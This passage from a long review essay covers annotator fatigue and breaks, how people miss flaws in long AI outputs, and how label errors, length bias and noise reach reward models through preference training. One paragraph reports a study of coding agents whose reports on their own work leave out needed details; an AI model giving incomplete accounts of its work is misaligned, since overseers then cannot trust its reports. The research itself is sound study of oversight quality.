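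Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of cancer-free cases wrongly called abnormal rose from 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning. The equivalent in text correction would be marking more correct words as wrong, which a test that counted only missed errors would not detect.

Showing people the same item twice, without telling them, can distinguish one person's inconsistency from disagreement between people. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, used 80 hidden repeats to check annotators who judged whether examples were annoying. One annotator gave the same label both times on 61 of the 80, and another on 67. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for one group of papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days,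 but stayed flat within each batch. That looks more like a change of standard between days than increasing tiredness during each day. Hidden repeats in the Setswana project would have shown whether each student had become less consistent or the three had only come to disagree more with one another.

Practice can also hide fatigue. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, gave 25 people AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again. The second time, they took 5.9 minutes per dialogue, down from 6.6. Agreement rose only slightly, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. The psychologists and communication experts listed an average of 3.3 possible consequences of giving in to the influence, up from 2.3,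 while the parents, teachers and teenagers listed about as many as before.

The experts may have improved through practice, but they had also seen those 30 dialogues before, and everyone had attended a question session after the first round. There was no answer key, so a longer list of consequences isn't necessarily better.

*Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) distinguishes slips, where people know the right label but fail to apply it, from mistakes, where they don't know it. The researchers predicted that slips would become more common towards the end of a sequence of 20 items, while mistakes would become rarer with practice. If, for example, slips rose from 2% to 5% of labels while mistakes fell from 8% to 5%, the total error rate would stay at 10%, and measuring only overall accuracy would miss the rise in slips, which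 breaks might reduce.

### Breaks and changes of task

Some projects already limit how long annotators work without a break. The annotators of *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of 3,000 memes, worked six or seven hours a day in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, with compulsory breaks of 10 to 15 minutes. The organisers set a soft limit of 40 to 50 memes a day because annotators reported becoming less attentive beyond that point. These reports are a sensible basis for a limit, but the organisers didn't measure whether accuracy also fell after 40 to 50 memes.

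*Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) tested much shorter breaks on Mechanical Turk. Workers rated Wikipedia articles, decided whether two database entries described the same thing, or identified the subjects of images. Some got no breaks, some played a small gambling game with part of their earnings, and others read a comic. Each of the nine combinations of task and break condition had 30 workers, and at least an hour of work was available. The table converts the paper's regression results into the average number of tasks per worker.

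| Task | No breaks | Game | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| Database entries | 13 | 17 (not significant) | 36 |
| Images | 48 | 22 | 71 (not significant) |

Breaks kept people working longer on the two tasks that required more thought. On the fast image task, the game made people quit sooner, perhaps because it interrupted an easy rhythm. Accuracy and speed improved slightly with breaks, but not significantly.

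The accuracy result is hard to interpret because breaks also changed who stayed. If tired people carry on because of a comic, the condition with breaks will include work from people who would otherwise have quit. Average accuracy could then stay the same even if breaks made each person more accurate. A better test of whether breaks reduce errors would require everyone to complete the same amount of work.

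Changing the task is another way to relieve monotony. In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) tested how the order of small writing tasks affected crowd workers' performance. They ran three experiments, with 183, 173 and 201 workers. The easy tasks were proofreading checks, such as fixing a word that appeared twice in a row. The hard tasks involved rewriting a sentence, for example by shortening or paraphrasing it. Most workers did three tasks in a row, and the researchers measured performance on the last.

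People took 14.9 seconds on average to fix a repeated word after doing the same check on two other sentences, compared with 18.5 seconds after doing two different checks on the same sentence. They started typing a paraphrase after 16 seconds if they had first judged how awkward the sentence sounded and chosen a better wording, and after 47 seconds if they began with the paraphrase. None of the experiments found a difference in quality.

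These results favour repeating one kind of check when proofreading many sentences, at least for speed. But the median sequence lasted only 132 seconds, far too short to show whether changing tasks would help someone who had been correcting text for hours.

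## How well people judge long AI outputs

Annotators who judge AI outputs make the same types of errors as workers who correct text, but these errors look different and are harder to count. Annotators may be judging a few paragraphs, a research report with hundreds of claims, or a record of everything a software agent did.

### From text errors to label errors

When annotators judge AI outputs, a miss is a flaw they don't notice, such as a false date in a fluent paragraph. In a wrong correction, the annotator sees that a sentence is wrong but misidentifies the problem or replaces one false statement with another. An introduced error is a criticism of something that was right.

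A preference label records none of this, and a single missed flaw can reverse the label. Suppose an annotator picks whichever answer seems to have fewer flaws and chooses at random if the two seem equal. The table shows how often this annotator would pick the worse answer.

| Chance of noticing each flaw | No flaws against one | Four flaws against five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 42% |
| 60% | 20% | 35% |
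| 90% | 5% | 17% |

The answers differ by one flaw in both columns, but reversals are more common in the second because an annotator who happens to miss two flaws in one answer and none in the other will get the comparison wrong. If the annotator also has a 10% chance of wrongly criticising something in each answer, the 20% in the table rises to 23%.

Several findings from proofreading should also apply to judging long AI outputs. Readers who mentally correct errors as they read will probably do the same with a chatbot's text. They still have to remember the second paragraph to notice that the ninth contradicts it, and an obvious flaw may still distract them from a subtle one.

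Other features of text correction don't carry over to judging AI answers. Someone correcting a scan can compare it with the original page, while an annotator often has to find the evidence. There may also be no single right answer, since two good replies to a question about grief can share almost no sentences. Flaws also differ in importance. A wrong dose of medicine matters more than ten clumsy sentences, so two annotators who notice every flaw can still disagree about which answer is better. Finally, an AI answer can persuade its reader, whereas a scanning error such as "Sotde" can't.

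### Judging a summary whole or in pieces

Asking annotators about one clause at a time is the nearest equivalent to cutting an article into paragraphs. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compares this with judging a summary as a whole. It first surveys 162 papers on systems that write summaries of 150 words or more, and finds that 73% reported no human evaluation of those long summaries. Of the 44 papers that did, 37 had people judge each summary as a whole, and only 12 reported inter-annotator agreement.

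In the experiment, freelancers judged whether 120 summaries were faithful to their sources. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words and covered science fiction stories or biomedical articles of several thousand words. Some freelancers rated each summary as a whole. Others judged whether the source supported one highlighted clause at a time, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. Three people judged every summary under each method. The table gives the average standard deviation of their scores, which measures how much the scores differed on a 100-point scale.

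| Summaries | Judged whole | Judged by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Part of this improvement comes from how the scores were calculated. People who rated the article summaries as a whole used a scale from 0 to 5, so a difference of one step was worth 20 points. In a summary of 25 clauses, disagreeing about one clause moves the score by only 4 points. Each method also had different raters, and those who judged clauses saw suggested passages highlighted in the source. Closer agreement doesn't prove that the raters who judged clauses caught more errors, and both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order. The experiment does show that scores built from small judgements are steadier, so a researcher needs fewer scores to compare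 two systems.

Judging every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues also tested the effect of each annotator judging only half of them. The ranking of the summaries stayed close to the ranking based on every clause, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 (1 means an identical order), but the standard deviation rose by 30–40%. When annotators judged 30% of the clauses or fewer, the scores for article summaries varied more than ratings of the whole summary did.

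This simulation reused the full set of judgements, so nobody did less work, and it can't show whether people judge more carefully when they have less to do. Sampling also suits texts with many errors, which the summaries of the time had. If a summary contains one false clause, an annotator who checks a random half has a 50% chance of skipping it, and three annotators with separate samples will all skip it 12.5% of the time. Sampling would therefore often miss the few flaws in a strong model's answer.

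A smaller test measured accuracy directly. Annotators checked 50 clauses that the researchers had made false and 50 that they had left alone, and judged 93% of them correctly. The median time per clause was 41 seconds, but for the first five clauses of a summary it was 116 seconds, because the annotators were still getting to know the source. Highlighting the relevant passages shortened this early period but didn't improve accuracy. Splitting a report among ten annotators would repeat the start-up time, because all ten would have to learn what the report is about.

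Accuracy depended heavily on who the annotators were. On a similar qualifying test, experienced Mechanical Turk workers were right 62% of the time, where guessing would score about 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%.

### Why annotators overlook factual errors

Unlike the annotators who judged summaries, people who rate chatbots usually don't have a source in front of them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) showed how easily confident wording misleads them. The researchers gave several models either no style instruction or a hidden instruction to answer in a cautious, authoritative, simple or complex style. Crowd workers then marked which answers contained specific kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers in which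 the crowd workers and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowd workers found fewer. Even if every mark the workers made was right, they caught roughly half of the flawed cautious answers and less than a tenth of the flawed authoritative ones. The researchers' rates are imprecise because the 300 answers were split among five styles, with about 60 in each. The researchers also weren't neutral judges, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer factual statements to get wrong. But the gap between researchers and workers on authoritative answers is too wide to result from small samples.

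Individual workers probably noticed more errors than these figures suggest. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues took the most common of four people's marks on each answer and counted a tie as half an error. If each worker has a 30% chance of noticing an error, this method would count only about 22% of errors. A majority vote would similarly lower detection of the repeated "the".

Inattention is a poor explanation, because the workers passed their attention checks. When the researchers included an answer written for a different request, workers rated it lower than the genuine one more than 97% of the time. But an off-topic answer is obvious at a glance and easier to notice than a false date.

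Lack of time is a more plausible explanation. The workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read the request and both answers, check each answer for at least seven kinds of error, and look up doubtful facts on Wikipedia or Google. Few people could look up more than one or two facts that quickly.

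Workers also mistakenly marked the mismatched answers as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on what the user asked. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of an answer and let it influence their other judgements. When a separate group rated overall quality, factual errors lowered the score far less than refusals did. An annotator can therefore miss a false claim, or find it and give it little weight.

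Models improved quickly after 2023, but people still had trouble judging long factual answers. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built 100 pairs of answers of roughly five to eight sentences and planted one to three factual errors in one answer of each pair. In one pair, the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys in one answer and nine in the other. Three non-expert annotators called 18% of the comparisons a tie and picked the more accurate answer in 76.8% of the rest.

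That means annotators were right in 63% of all comparisons and wrong in 19%. If the wrong choices were unlucky guesses, there should have been about as many lucky ones. On that assumption, they knew which answer was worse in only 44% of the comparisons.

The researchers gave the same pairs to AI annotators. GPT-4o with a simple instruction to pick the better answer was right 63% of the time, and 81% with tools that included web search. With much more detailed instructions, it was right 78% of the time without tools and 80% with them. The best AI annotators beat the people by three or four points, but with only 100 pairs that gap could easily be chance. Counting each human tie as half right would lower the human figure to 72% and widen the gap.

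Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue may have worsened the human annotators' performance, but they didn't test this. Their AI results are a reason to doubt it, because a model doesn't get tired, yet it did worse than the humans when given the simple instruction. Either better instructions or access to evidence removed most of the model's disadvantage, and the same changes might have helped the human annotators, whether or not they were tired.

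### Disagreements that more care wouldn't settle

Careful annotators also disagree. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three university students check 786 facts from 18 AI-written biographies. The students had training, practice items and full internet access. All three agreed on 685 facts (87%). The researchers then sorted 50 of the disputed facts by the reason for the disagreement.

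| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different strictness | 35% | Whether defending Egypt from its enemies means that Ramesses III "established" its stability |
| Ambiguous or subjective claim | 26% | Whether modelling at a fashion event shows someone's "appeal in the fashion industry" |
| Annotator's mistake | 24% | Overlooking an actor's award because his Wikipedia page doesn't mention it |
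| Different interpretation | 15% | Whether *City of Men* is a television series, when a film has the same title |

More care would have settled only about a quarter of these disputes. If the 50 reviewed were typical, about 24 of the 786 facts, or 3%, had a mistake that disagreement revealed. The true number of mistakes must be at least as high, because there was no dispute when all three students made the same mistake.

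In the award example, a mistaken criticism led some of the students to reject a true statement. An annotator who searches briefly and finds nothing can easily conclude that a claim is false. This error should become more common as claims become more obscure.

Few AI outputs are as clear-cut as biographical facts. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), two people judged whether coding agents' reports on their own work contained the information needed to answer particular questions about it. They agreed on 32 of 45 items (71%, kappa 0.44). Many of the reports gave the general fact but left out details, so the verdict depended on how much detail each person thought was enough. One of them differed in strictness from an automated judge on 11 items, always in the same direction, which looks more like a different standard than repeated mistakes. The exact level of agreement is uncertain with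 only 45 items, but most of the 13 disagreements between the two people were probably not due to carelessness.

### Experts checking research reports

The hardest material in the recent studies is the "deep research" report, for which an AI agent searches the web and writes a long, referenced answer to a specialist question. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts can check such reports under favourable conditions. The experts were PhD students who had published in the field. They wrote the research questions themselves, and each chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. They knew the task contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to get full pay.

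The researchers picked about 40 claims from each report for the experts to judge, and hid claims with known answers among them. Most of the hidden claims were sentences from the reports to which the researchers had added a realistic error, such as an invented reference, reversed cause and effect, or a conclusion broader than the evidence. The experts labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence.

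The experts misjudged about 56 of the 143 hidden claims. They would have done better by calling every claim unsupported, which would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims contained planted errors and only 23 were sound. Huang and colleagues don't report missed errors separately, but the totals give a range. At most 23 of the experts' mistakes were rejections of sound claims, so at least 33 were planted errors that they accepted. They therefore missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors.

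The answer key seems reliable. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims and explained how they had made them, the experts agreed with the key 99.3% of the time. The experts' accuracy also rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and reasons of increasingly capable AI agents. They could recognise the errors once they had the evidence, so their difficulty was mostly in finding it.

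The study probably underestimates how much an ordinary reader would miss, because the experts were given each claim to judge, much as workers in Soylent's Fix stage are given a marked patch. Someone reading a whole report would also have to decide which of its hundreds of claims to check. But 15 reports at three per expert implies only five experts, so the 60.8% could be quite different with another group.

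Checking was slow. The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert time, about two-thirds of it in the first round. The first-round hours suggest 17 to 25 minutes per claim, depending on whether they cover all 944 claims in the dataset or only the 621 that the outside experts judged. Comparing whole reports is expensive too. *ReportLogic* (2026) paid 25 annotators about $28 per pair of reports, close to the average hourly pay in the DeepFact study, and an expert then re-examined each pair along with the annotators' reasons.

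Records of an agent's steps are longer still, but checking them can be quicker per item. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two specialists in language technology checked 20 complete records from research agents, each with about 155 actions and 286 claims. This took 25 to 50 hours, or 10 to 20 seconds per action or claim. Before the two discussed their verdicts, their agreement had a kappa of 0.83.

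The table puts these measurements next to the earlier ones. Some of the times are estimates from total hours or pay.

| Study | What people judged | Time per item | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | A pair of chatbot answers | Under 3 minutes | Marked 4.3% of ordinary answers as having factual errors, against the researchers' 20.3% |
| Krishna and colleagues | A clause, with its source | 41 seconds | 93% correct |
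| Zhao and colleagues | A fact from a biography | About 46 seconds | All three agreed on 87% |
| *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* | An action or claim in an agent's record | 10–20 seconds | Kappa of 0.83 |
| Huang and colleagues | A claim in a research report | 17–25 minutes | 60.8% correct |

The experts who spent the most time on each item had one of the poorest results, presumably because their claims were the hardest to check. A claim in an agent's record is easier to check if the record includes the page the agent read, whereas a claim in a research report may depend on several technical papers that the annotator must first find. These figures therefore can't show how extra time would affect the same annotator's results on the same claim.

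The 20 agent records had no planted errors, so the kappa of 0.83 does not measure accuracy. In a pilot by Huang and colleagues, a second annotator from a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first, which raised their agreement but not their accuracy.

### Three effects that length combines

Longer outputs contain more errors, so annotators miss more of them even if they catch the same proportion. Longer outputs are also harder to check and often get less time per word, which makes annotators less likely to notice any given error.

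Zhao and colleagues measured the first effect by asking GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checking the facts automatically. At 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were right, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, the longer biography contains nearly nine times as many errors. Accuracy fell less for descriptions of places, events and other non-human subjects, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

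Zhao and colleagues also tested why accuracy fell. Making the first sentence of a biography false had almost no effect on the accuracy of the rest. The amount of text before a passage of fixed length also had little effect. But a model was less accurate when it wrote 400 words on one part of someone's life than when it divided the 400 words between two parts. They conclude that the model gives the details it is most certain of first and then has to fill the space with less certain ones. Those later details are likely to be obscure, which would make the extra errors harder to check.

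Long outputs are also harder to check even when the writing is clear. A sentence may depend on a definition three pages earlier, and the evidence for a conclusion may be scattered over several sources. Reviewers also spend less time per word when the text gets longer but the fee or deadline stays the same. For example, Hosking and colleagues paid the same amount for every pair of answers within a task, and the crowd workers who skimmed summaries of scientific papers spent hardly any more time on the long ones.

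An invented example shows how the effects add up. It starts with a 100-word answer that has one flaw, then applies the 8.6-fold increase to a 500-word answer.

| Answer | Flaws | Detection rate | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1 | 60% | 0.4 |
| 500 words, with more errors | 8.6 | 60% | 3.4 |
| 500 words, also harder to check | 8.6 | 50% | 4.3 |
| 500 words, also with less time per word | 8.6 | 40% | 5.2 |

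The number of missed flaws rises from 0.4 to 5.2, and well over half of the increase occurs because the long answer contains more flaws. An annotator who checked the long answer just as carefully could still miss eight times as many. A developer who sees only the missed flaws might blame poor concentration and schedule more breaks, when shorter answers would help more.

Declining attention could be a fourth effect, but none of these studies isolates it. Huang and colleagues noticed in their pilot that annotators focused closely on the first several claims of a report and did worse later, but they give no measurements. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers marked more factual errors in both the shortest and the longest answers, which could equally be due to the answers themselves or to how the workers read them.

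A study could isolate the effect of attention by planting the same false claim at random positions in short and long outputs, and giving annotators the evidence they need to check it and the same time per word. If they still caught the claim less often in the long output, and less often near its end than near its beginning, the difference would be hard to explain by the number of errors, the difficulty of checking or a shortage of time.

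## How label errors reach the trained model

One wrong preference label among many thousands has little effect on a trained model. Wrong labels do more harm when most of them err in the same direction, because of how a reward model turns choices into scores.

The standard reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for comparing things in pairs. It gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

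P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a developer changes a language model so that it outputs a single number, used as a response's score, then adjusts it to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2.20 gives 90%. If annotators prefer A in a share p of comparisons, the gap that fits best is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

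### Random errors

Suppose careful judges would prefer A to B 90% of the time, but 20% of labels flip at random and record the opposite choice. With a flip rate of ε and a true preference of p, the share of labels that favour A is

ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how many preference labels have flipped. In this example, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 74%, and the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still scores higher, but the reward model learns a mild preference instead of a strong one.

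More labels help with random errors, because the observed share settles near 74%, well above half. For a close comparison, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels (1 ÷ 0.6²) to reach the same precision as with no flipped labels. The developer can also use the majority vote of several annotators. If one answer is clearly better and three independent annotators each choose wrongly 20% of the time, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. With five annotators, this falls to 5.8%.

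These calculations assume that most labels are right. The labels would also favour A 74% of the time if judges preferred A only 10% of the time and 80% of the labels were flipped, and no one could rule that out from the labels alone.

### Errors that depend on length

Voting and extra labels stop helping when annotators miss more flaws in long answers than in short ones. Suppose annotators have an 80% chance of noticing each of 2 flaws in a short answer, and a 50% chance of noticing each of 3 flaws in a long one. On average they notice 1.6 flaws in the short answer and 1.5 in the long one, so the long answer looks slightly better even though it has more flaws.

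The table shows how often an annotator would correctly choose the short answer if they picked whichever answer seemed to have fewer flaws and guessed when the two seemed equal.

| Flaws seen in the short answer | Flaws seen in the long answer | Chooses the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 66% |
| 80% | 50% | 46% |

The annotator in the last row sees more flaws than the one in the second row but gives worse labels. The annotator in the second row is equally careless with both answers and so still ranks them in the right order.

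Adding more annotators like the one in the last row would make matters worse. The majority of three such annotators would choose the long answer 56% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 80% of the time. A developer would probably take such consistent majorities as good evidence that the long answer was better. If many training pairs follow this pattern, the reward model can fit the labels more closely by giving long answers extra points, and it will then do the same for new answers.

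### Biases shared across a workforce

Length is one thing that could push many labels in the same direction, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions could be another. It proposes that annotators under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that validate a distressed user's feelings at once and leave advice until later. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but reports no measurements. The evidence of strain it cites comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material, rather than from comparing chatbot answers.

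One example shows how a small bias could affect the score gap. If 20% of labels come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain style, the overall preference for that style rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the score gap.

The last stage of training can magnify this. In the ideal case, the trained model's odds of writing A instead of B are the original model's odds multiplied by e^(gap ÷ λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, adding 0.12 to the gap multiplies the odds by 3.3. In the length example, annotators prefer the worse answer 54% of the time, which is a gap of 0.17 and would multiply that answer's odds by 5.5.

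If annotators also resemble each other, the developer has less information than the number of labels suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation doesn't change the size of the 3-point bias, but it makes the bias harder to measure.

The proposed audit would give models 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety questions, then measure how early and how strongly the answers validate the user's feelings. Validation concentrated in answers about trauma and loneliness would fit the hypothesis, but a company could also have chosen that style on purpose. A direct test would check whether annotators' preferences change as they see more distressing material, but only the companies and their contractors hold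 the records needed for it.

The fatigue studies show that labels can drift over weeks of work, but they don't show that tired annotators all drift in the same direction. Time pressure seems more likely to bias annotators as a group against short answers, because annotators in a hurry could all skim the long answers and miss their flaws.

### Experiments with noisy labels

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested how label errors affect reward models by flipping 30% of the labels in four public datasets. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. Because guessing is right half the time, a model at the low end of that range could be close to chance. If it started at 65% accuracy and kept 79% of it, it would score only 51%. The predicted preferences also moved towards 50%, as the formula implies.

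Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on about 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula predicts similar thresholds of 19% for a true preference of 90% and 25% for a nearly even one. Most of the damage did not show up in accuracy, which fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were wrong.

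Wu also tested how wrong labels affect the answers a reward model selects. Another model generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model trained on noisy labels selected the answer it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and it disappeared at 50%. The noisy models' scores still kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

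The effect also depended on which labels were swapped. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of the test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed 23%, and swapping 30% at random reversed 20%. This is a problem for annotation because people are most likely to choose wrongly when two answers seem nearly equal. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes disagreement in preference data as higher for complex or ambiguous prompts.

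Mistakes on close comparisons are also the hardest to repair. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), an algorithm reversed 27% to 85% of the flipped labels, depending on how clear-cut the comparisons were, and 98–99% of its reversals were correct. The paper concludes that no method can undo flips on close comparisons.

Asking annotators to explain their choices may not expose wrong labels either. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and sometimes asked them to justify the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. Errors can also enter after annotators finish. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Only manual inspection revealed the bug, months after the dataset's release.

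In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) give the most direct comparison of random and systematic errors. They flipped some labels at random and others to favour shorter answers. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on preference labels without training a separate reward model. They also used Dr.DPO and their own GAPO, two variants of DPO that cope better with random noise. The table shows how often the trained model ranked the preferred test answer higher.

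| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, random | Dr.DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of labels based on answer length harmed ordinary DPO more than flipping 40% at random. Dr.DPO did worse than guessing, which suggests that it learned the planted preference for short answers and didn't just lose the real preference.

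The model was small, with 2.8 billion parameters, and the results are a little erratic. Ordinary DPO did better with 20% of labels flipped by length than with 10%, so gaps of two or three points may be chance. The planted bias was also the opposite of the one workers would introduce by missing flaws in long answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also reports sharp falls in accuracy when the chance of a flip depended on features of the item, including length. Systematic errors aren't always worse than random ones, though. In the simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, flips tied to an irrelevant feature did about as much harm as random flips when the features followed a bell curve.

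All of these experiments added errors to labels that already contained some. *RLTHF* (2025) instead tried to remove errors by reversing human labels that a model disagreed with. The reversed labels made up 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a dataset of summaries. Language models trained on the altered labels improved more than models trained on the originals, so the reversals probably corrected more errors than they introduced. Some of the reversed labels may still have recorded unusual but genuine preferences rather than mistakes.

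### Why reward models favour long answers

Many reward models favour long answers. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on pairs of chatbot answers where people had preferred the shorter one. The models agreed with people on only 20% to 51% of these pairs. Choosing such pairs also picks out cases where people wrongly preferred the shorter answer, so even an unbiased model would probably agree with people somewhat less often than usual.

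Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models compare correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words when concise and 477 when verbose. An older model picked the correct solution more often when it was verbose, while several newer ones picked it less often. The newer models' developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

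Flaws that workers miss in long answers could explain why reward models come to favour length, but readers may also like longer answers for good reasons. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from information. When they repeated an answer's text three times, the repeated version won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Asking for a detailed answer raised the win rate, and asking for a concise one lowered it. Extra words seem to help only when they add information. The judge was GPT-4, so the experiment is better evidence about AI feedback than about human feedback. It also can't rule out that the judge missed flaws in the detailed answers,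 which have more places where flaws can go unnoticed.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right length for a response depends on the question. An open-ended request for an explanation calls for more detail than a narrow factual question. Their ordinary reward model agreed with human labels 62.2% of the time. Agreement fell to 59.1% and 57.9% with two methods that suppressed the preference for length, and rose to 63.2% with their own method, which varies the effect of length with the prompt.

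These results are good evidence that length helps predict what annotators choose, but not that they chose well. Bu and colleagues used the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers to decide which pairs were "length-sensitive". A pair where annotators chose a long answer because they missed its flaws would look the same as one where they valued the detail.

A third explanation is the label noise itself, regardless of annotators' opinions of length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. Random swaps don't favour long answers, so the noise seems to have made the smaller reward model rely more on a simple feature it already used. Careless labelling could therefore increase the preference for length even if annotators were equally careless with short and long answers.

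These studies can't show how much each explanation contributes. To test this, researchers could have annotators choose between a short and a long answer, show them a verified list of the flaws in both, and let them choose again. If many switched to the short answer, missed flaws would explain part of the original preference for the long one. If few did, that preference would more likely reflect a liking for detail.

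Penalising length alone can create a new problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward that fell as answers got longer. The answers became shorter, but they also became more confident and, on open-ended factual questions, less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. If annotators overlook errors in confident answers, as they did in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, they might not notice the decline in accuracy.

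### Corrected text and test labels

When developers use human-corrected text as training examples, the model is trained to reproduce any errors the corrector left in. The worker in the opening example returned a text that still had 24 errors, and training would treat all 24 as correct. Scattered slips should do little harm, by analogy with random flips, but errors that correctors regularly overlook would appear often enough for the model to learn them. If the model wrote the original draft, training would also reinforce any of its own mistakes that the corrector missed. These effects are inferred from how such training works, not measured.

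Errors in test labels distort measured progress. The formula for flipped labels also applies to tests in which a model chooses between two answers. If 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 90% of the time appears to score 82%, and one that is right 95% of the time appears to score 86%. A gain of 5 points appears as 4, and a perfect model scores only 90%.

Errors shared between the training and test labels are worse than unshared ones because they can make a worse model score higher than a better one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a bias in the training labels becomes invisible when the same annotators label the test set. Suppose 10% of test labels are wrong because annotators overlooked flaws in the longer answer. A reward model that had learned to make the same mistakes could score 100%, while one that judged every pair correctly would score 90%, so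 the developer would choose the worse model.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers, even if the labels are correct, can reliably show whether a change to a reward model removed a bias, overcorrected it or replaced it with another. A language model trained on the new rewards may write answers unlike any in the test. The researchers therefore recommend checking the trained model's answers for correctness, length, overconfidence and flattery.

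## Ways to reduce errors on long tasks

A requester decides how much each annotator reads, what they record, who checks their work and what help they get. Each of these choices can reduce the number of flaws annotators miss on long tasks, but all of them add time and several introduce new errors.

### Splitting a text and leaving the rest visible

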